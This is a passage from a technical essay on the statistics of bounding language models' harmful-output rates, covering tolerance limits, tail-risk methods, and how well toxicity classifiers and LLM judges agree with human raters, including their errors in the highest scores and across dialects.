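An interval 0.05 wide is wider than the average it estimates. Even if we knew the exact average, we could infer little about the worst outputs. By Markov's inequality, the share of scores at or above a threshold t is at most the average divided by t. With an average of 0.047, up to 9.4% of scores could be 0.5 or higher, or every output could score exactly 0.047.

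To show through Markov's inequality that at most 5% of scores reach 0.5, the evaluator would need an upper bound below 0.025 on the average score. Counting the answers that reach 0.5 works much better. If none of 529 randomly chosen answers did, the evaluator could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of all answers would. If 26 did, the upper limit would be about 6.8%.

If the score were a calibrated probability of harm for the outputs being tested, the average would equal the expected share of harmful outputs, and an average of 0.047 would mean that about 4.7% of outputs were harmful. The CELEUS experiment does not show that ToxicBERT's scores are calibrated in this way. The classifier also read each prompt together with the answer, so a toxic prompt could lead to a high score even if the model politely declined to continue it.

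### Why a normal curve fits badly

Toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1. If a model usually behaves well, most of its scores are close to 0, and a confident classifier may put many of the rest close to 1. If 96% of outputs score 0.01 and 4% score 0.93, the average is again 0.047, and the standard deviation is 0.18.

A normal curve with these values has about 40% of its area below zero. Its 95th and 99th percentiles are 0.34 and 0.47, but the true values are 0.01 and 0.93. An evaluator with a large sample would therefore claim that 99% of outputs score below 0.5, when 4% score far above it. With a small sample, the problem is the same as with the jammed autoinjectors. A sample of 20 outputs contains no high score 44% of the time, and the calculated limit is then close to 0.01.

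Transforming the scores would not help here. A logarithmic scale can spread out the values near 0, but it leaves two separate groups.

Wilks's distribution-free limits remain valid whatever the distribution of the scores. As with the reactor calculations, they need no fewer samples than counting passes and failures, but they let the evaluator choose the threshold afterwards. Regulators know what happens to fuel cladding at 2,200 °F, but nobody can say in general how text that scores 0.7 affects a reader, so that flexibility is less useful here.

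### Bounding the average of the worst outputs

Scores, unlike a pass/fail count, can be used to bound the average of the worst scores. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes a distribution-free method that sorts the sampled scores and uses a goodness-of-fit test to find a curve that, with the chosen confidence, lies below the true cumulative distribution everywhere. That one curve gives upper bounds on the overall average, any percentile, and the average of the tail, such as the worst 5% of scores.

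In the example with two groups of scores, the worst 5% average 0.75, a problem that can't be seen from the overall average of 0.047. The calculation doesn't require assuming a tail shape, because no score can exceed 1 and any part of the population that the sample may have missed can be given that maximum.

The bound on the average of the worst 5% of scores depends heavily on how the method allows for high scores the sample missed. Suppose that all of 1,000 sampled scores are 0.01 or lower. The simplest band, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, still allows 3.9% of the population to score higher, because it has to hold at every score simultaneously. If all of those scored 1, the worst 5% would average 0.78. An evaluator who uses only the largest of the 1,000 scores can bound the share above 0.01 at 0.3%, which limits the average of the worst 5% to 0.07. For a plain 95/95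 claim, the DKW band needs 600 scores with none above the limit, about ten times as many as Wilks's method.

Later work has tried to make such bounds tighter and apply them to language models. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the original approach often overestimates the risk. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses the gap between machine scores and human judgement. Its method rejects answers whose machine score is above a threshold, which is set so that the tail average of the human scores stays within a target.

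This is the right quantity to control, but the experiments used the output of a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, in place of human scores. The researchers then retrained the same classifier on biased data to supply the machine scores. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts the threshold as the data change, made the same substitution. The tests show that the statistics work when one classifier stands in for people, but two versions of the same classifier may share errors that people would notice. These examples come from research papers, not from the system cards that developers publish with new models, so they don't show whether any developer bounds a score's upper tail in practice.

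### Agreement with human judgement

Some graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and human annotators rated 80 examples for severity on a scale from 1 to 5. For final answers, the correlation between judges and people was 0.82, compared with 0.78 between people. They gave exactly the same rating 87% of the time.

High agreement can be misleading when most outputs are safe. If two judges each label 92% of outputs safe at random, they will agree on about 85% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

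kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that some judges matched others on about 85% of safety labels, but with a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.07. For violence and extremism, one of these judges had a kappa of 0.64, so a judge that works for one kind of harm may be nearly useless for another.

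In *Chain of Risk*, kappa between judges and people at the "unsafe" threshold was 0.74 for final answers. That is good agreement, but the 80 examples were a balanced sample, with far more unsafe answers than most models would give in ordinary use.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) found weaker agreement on replies from AI counsellors. A model graded each reply for severity, and grades of 2 or higher counted as harmful. The model agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of replies, with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison left out replies that an expert judged neutral. Those were probably the hardest cases, so agreement near the threshold may be lower than these figures.

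Evaluators can use human labels to set the threshold. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) did this for a score of how well an assistant's answer showed understanding of a danger. Three people labelled 225 answers, and the researchers chose the threshold at which the score best matched the majority label. This ties the score to human judgement, but 225 answers leave some uncertainty about where the threshold should be, and another model's answers might need a different one.

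A judge can also give a verdict without a score. In *DailySafe* (2026), pass/fail safety verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual audit in 269 of 300 cases, so with 95% confidence the judge would match the audit in at least 86% of similar cases. The judge's error rate of around 10% is a serious problem for a claim that at most 5% of outputs are harmful.

The effect depends on which mistakes the judge makes. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that people relabelled 11.3% of the outputs judged unsafe as safe, but disagreed with only 1.7% of the "safe" verdicts. The researchers call their judge conservative. If the same rates applied to a model for which the judge flagged 3% of outputs, about 2.7% of all outputs would be harmful and flagged, and another 1.6% would be harmful but judged safe. The true harm rate would be 4.3%, and the judge would miss more than a third of the harmful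 outputs. If the judge flagged nothing, 1.7% of outputs could still be harmful, so no number of "safe" verdicts would support a claim that 99% of outputs are safe.

### Accuracy in the upper tail

A tolerance limit depends most on the highest scores, and graders are often unreliable there. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected outputs from four models under adversarial prompting and kept those that a judge had scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. People then rated 6,642 of these outputs. They considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

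The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. Many performed close to chance. On outputs from one model, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful output higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the type of adversarial prompt. Guessing would give 50%. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because harmful outputs do not reliably score higher than harmless ones. Averaging several judges did not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

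This sample was harder than a typical one. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, and some of the adversarial methods kept the highest-scoring of many outputs, which also favours outputs the judge mistakenly scored too high. The number of harmful outputs that scored below 0.5 is unknown because nobody labelled the outputs in that range. But the highest scores determine a tolerance limit, so selecting for high scores makes the result more relevant to setting one.

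Some false alarms occur because a judge scores an answer by its subject instead of its content. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one judge gave scores near the top of its scale to irrelevant answers and even to repetitions of the prompt. Another judge, instructed to treat irrelevant answers as refusals, gave them low scores.

Judges can also rate harm as severe too often. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined medical decisions by AI systems. The judge called 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference standard. The clinicians gave a lower rating to 71% of the decisions that the judge rated severe. Kappa for potentially unsafe decisions was 0.21, although the clinicians also agreed with each other less about harm than about anything else they rated.

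Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what AI agents do with software tools, on a scale whose most severe level, 6, means that one harmful action led to a worse one. Three judges gave the same grade as a rule-based program more than 85% of the time and were off by less than 0.4 of a level on average. But they were least reliable at level 6, which they often missed because they noticed the worst single action but not the later step that made it worse.

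*ADVERSA* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Three judges scored models' answers over several rounds of conversation and disagreed mainly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. They agreed on all four answers that complied fully with a harmful request. But with only four such answers, we can conclude at 95% confidence only that the judges would agree on at least 47% of answers of this kind.

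### When the tested model changes

Developers often use toxicity scores to check whether a change has made a model safer, so the score has to mean the same thing before and after the change. Welbl and colleagues tested whether it does by reducing a language model's toxicity in several ways. They removed toxic documents from its training data, steered its word choices, and filtered its outputs. At least three people rated each of 300 outputs from every version.

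On average, people also found versions with lower Perspective scores less toxic. But after the strongest measures to reduce toxicity, most outputs that scored above 0.75 were false positives. In the version with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The measures had removed much of the toxic language, so misclassified harmless sentences made up a larger share of the high-scoring outputs.

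The classifier's errors also differed between dialects. When the researchers prompted this version with tweets in African-American English, it had a 22% chance of producing at least one output scored above 0.5 in 25 attempts, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both. Separate tolerance limits for each dialect would have shown a difference that the raters did not find.

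In engineering terms, a toxicity score is a measuring instrument whose error depends on the product, which here is the model. A balance that always reads half a unit high can be corrected after a check against a known weight, but a toxicity score needs new human labels for each model, particularly for the highest scores.

### Ranking models

Scores may still be good enough to show which of several systems is safest. Wang and colleagues compared ways to make vision-language models less harmful. GPT-4 and three human annotators separately judged the answers, and Perspective scored their toxicity. The table gives the share of harmful answers for two models.

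| Method | LLaVA, GPT-4 | LLaVA, people | ShareGPT4V, GPT-4 | ShareGPT4V, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45% | 48% | 18% | 22% |
| InferAligner | 34% | 41% | 14% | 18% |
| ECSO | 14% | 19% | 5% | 7% |
| SGM | 5% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

GPT-4 and the annotators ranked the methods in the same order, though GPT-4 usually labeled fewer answers harmful. Wang and colleagues published the toxicity scores only as a chart, but they report that SGM had the lowest average toxicity and that ECSO did better than InferAligner on explicitly toxic content. In these comparisons, the toxicity score and the harmful rate rank the methods in the same order.

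The differences were large, so this was an easy test. The benchmark also includes health, legal and financial advice, where an answer can be harmful without being rude. A method that made such advice more polite but no safer would lower the toxicity score and leave the harmful rate unchanged.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern for models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Automated safety judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, but their averages over many answers showed similar broad trends. Errors unrelated to the system partly cancel in a comparison of averages, but not in a claim about one system's worst 5% of answers.

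### An early warning

The best argument for scores is that they may show a model drifting towards failure before it produces any failures to count, much as measurements of an ageing weapon component can. Welbl and colleagues' results show that a score can keep changing after the failure count has almost reached zero. For each version of the model, they generated text without a prompt and looked at the highest Perspective score among 25 outputs.

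| Version of the model | Average highest score | Chance that at least one of 25 exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | 16% |
| Filtered training data | 0.24 | 4% |
| Filtered outputs | 0.21 | 1% |
| Filtered training data and outputs | 0.17 | 1% |
| Filtered training data and steering | 0.15 | 1% |
| All three | 0.11 | 0% |

The third, fourth and fifth versions have the same number of scores above 0.5, but their average highest scores differ. If a developer made the same changes in reverse, that average would rise from 0.15 to 0.21 before the count changed.

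The two measures do not always move together. *UniDetox* (2025) tested adding a short safety instruction to the language model GPT-2 XL. On held-out types of prompt, the chance of a score above 0.5 fell from 26% to 25%, while the average highest score rose from 0.40 to 0.42. Both changes are small and could be random variation, so a developer should not treat every small rise as a warning.

A real rise in scores may also have a harmless cause. Welbl and colleagues doubted whether lowering already low scores further would make the text less toxic to people, and the same doubt applies to increases. A new version that discusses gay people more often could score higher without being more toxic. The developer can check by asking people to read the highest-scoring outputs from both versions. A false alarm then wastes some reading time, whereas the same error in a tolerance limit would lead to a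 false claim about safety.

A classifier could also help people choose which outputs to read in a formal evaluation. In the CELEUS method, the actual value can be a human verdict, with 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and the prediction can be the classifier's score. The average verdict is then the share of harmful answers, so a bound on it is a bound on the failure rate. If the classifier is poor, the evaluator needs more human verdicts, but the confidence level still holds. The researchers describe human verdicts as one possible source of the actual values, though their experiments used benchmark labels and ToxicBERT. On benchmarks where each answer was right or wrong, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than random sampling with the standard betting method, but it still needed 3,156 to 5,840 labels for an interval 0.05 wide.
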